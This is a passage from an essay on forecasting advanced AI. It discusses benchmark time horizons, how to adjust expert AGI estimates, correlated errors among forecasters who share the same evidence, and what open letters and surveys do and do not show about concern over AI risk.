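In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, meaning that it would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take people eight hours. AI may already have done so. GPT-6 Astra's 80 percent horizon is between eight and ten hours if it is the same fraction of its 50 percent horizon as Claude Mythos Preview's was. Forecasters who were too cautious about benchmarks may also be too cautious about superintelligence, but that inference assumes that the same bias affects both forecasts.

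Suppose Astra did pass eight hours in September, about five months after the median expert predicted that this would take roughly four years. The same expert expected AGI in 2050, some 20 years after the eight-hour milestone. One way to correct the AGI forecast is to subtract the three and a half years by which the first forecast was off, which gives 2046. Another is to assume that the expert underestimates the speed of all progress by a factor of ten, which shrinks the 24 years until AGI to about two and a half and gives 2028.

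The right correction depends on what the expert thought would take those 20 years. If it was more of the same kind of progress, the error should carry over. If it was learning on the job, reliability and judgment, a fast-rising score on software tasks is weak evidence of how long those will take. The figures from OpenAI and Google partly support this caution, since they show agents still failing at one in five tasks that take about a quarter of an hour. But 20 years is a long time in a field that changes its methods every two or three. An expert whose errors have mostly been in one direction should move the later date too, and by more than three and a half years.

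Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at many image-reading tests, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans. Hinton was roughly right about the benchmark but wrong about the occupation, and a forecaster can also make the reverse error. Superintelligence is more like an occupation, or all occupations together, than a benchmark.

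### Forecasts that share their evidence

When several well-known forecasters move their dates in the same month, they may be reacting to the same evidence rather than each adding more. In November, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the AI researcher Paul Christiano all gave much more urgent warnings, all at least partly in response to METR's study of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's model also uses METR's time horizons, and Cotra works at METR. Mother Jones describes the people involved as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. These ties don't make the forecasters wrong, but if METR has misread Anthropic's records, all three will be wrong.

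The previous section used an invented likelihood ratio of 2 for METR's conclusion about the cause of the acceleration, which raises a reader's confidence from 50 to 67 percent. If the reader then hears three forecasters agree with the study and assigns each a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Almost all of the increase from 67 to 94 percent comes from counting the same study four times.

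A formula from statistics shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in researchers' forecasts have a correlation of 0.1, averaging forecasts from the 1,580 researchers AI Impacts surveyed is about as accurate as averaging ten independent forecasts. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about as accurate as averaging two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because researchers read the same papers and use the same models. The survey can therefore measure the average opinion of AI researchers quite precisely and still be a poor guide to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

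Forecasters who share evidence still add something, because they interpret it. Davidson read the same study and changed his mind only moderately about an explosion, and thezvi hardly changed his because he already believed most of it. Their reasons are more useful to a reader than their dates. A forecast based on different evidence, such as data on jobs and company profits instead of METR's chart, would be more useful still. Grace and colleagues list several older models that took very different approaches, and the models' median dates for human-level or transformative AI range from 2052 to after 3000. Those models are more independent of each other than this year's forecasts are, and the range is a fair indication of how much the answer depends on the method.

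### Signatures on open letters

People cite open letters in the same arguments as surveys, often with a count of signatures. In March 2023 thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with politicians, clergy and celebrities.

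The signatures on the 2025 statement don't show when the signers expect superintelligence or how likely they think it is. One person might reasonably sign because she expects it within two years, and another because he gives it a 5 percent chance by 2050 and considers even that too risky. Nobody counts the people who read the statement and declined to sign, so we don't know what share of readers signed. A survey, by contrast, includes the answers of people who aren't worried.

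The letters show that some people in the field worry about advanced AI. AI Impacts' survey is better evidence of this, because it measures how common the worry is and most of the respondents had probably not signed a letter. According to Portfolio, 51 percent of the researchers who answered in 2024 gave at least a 10 percent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.
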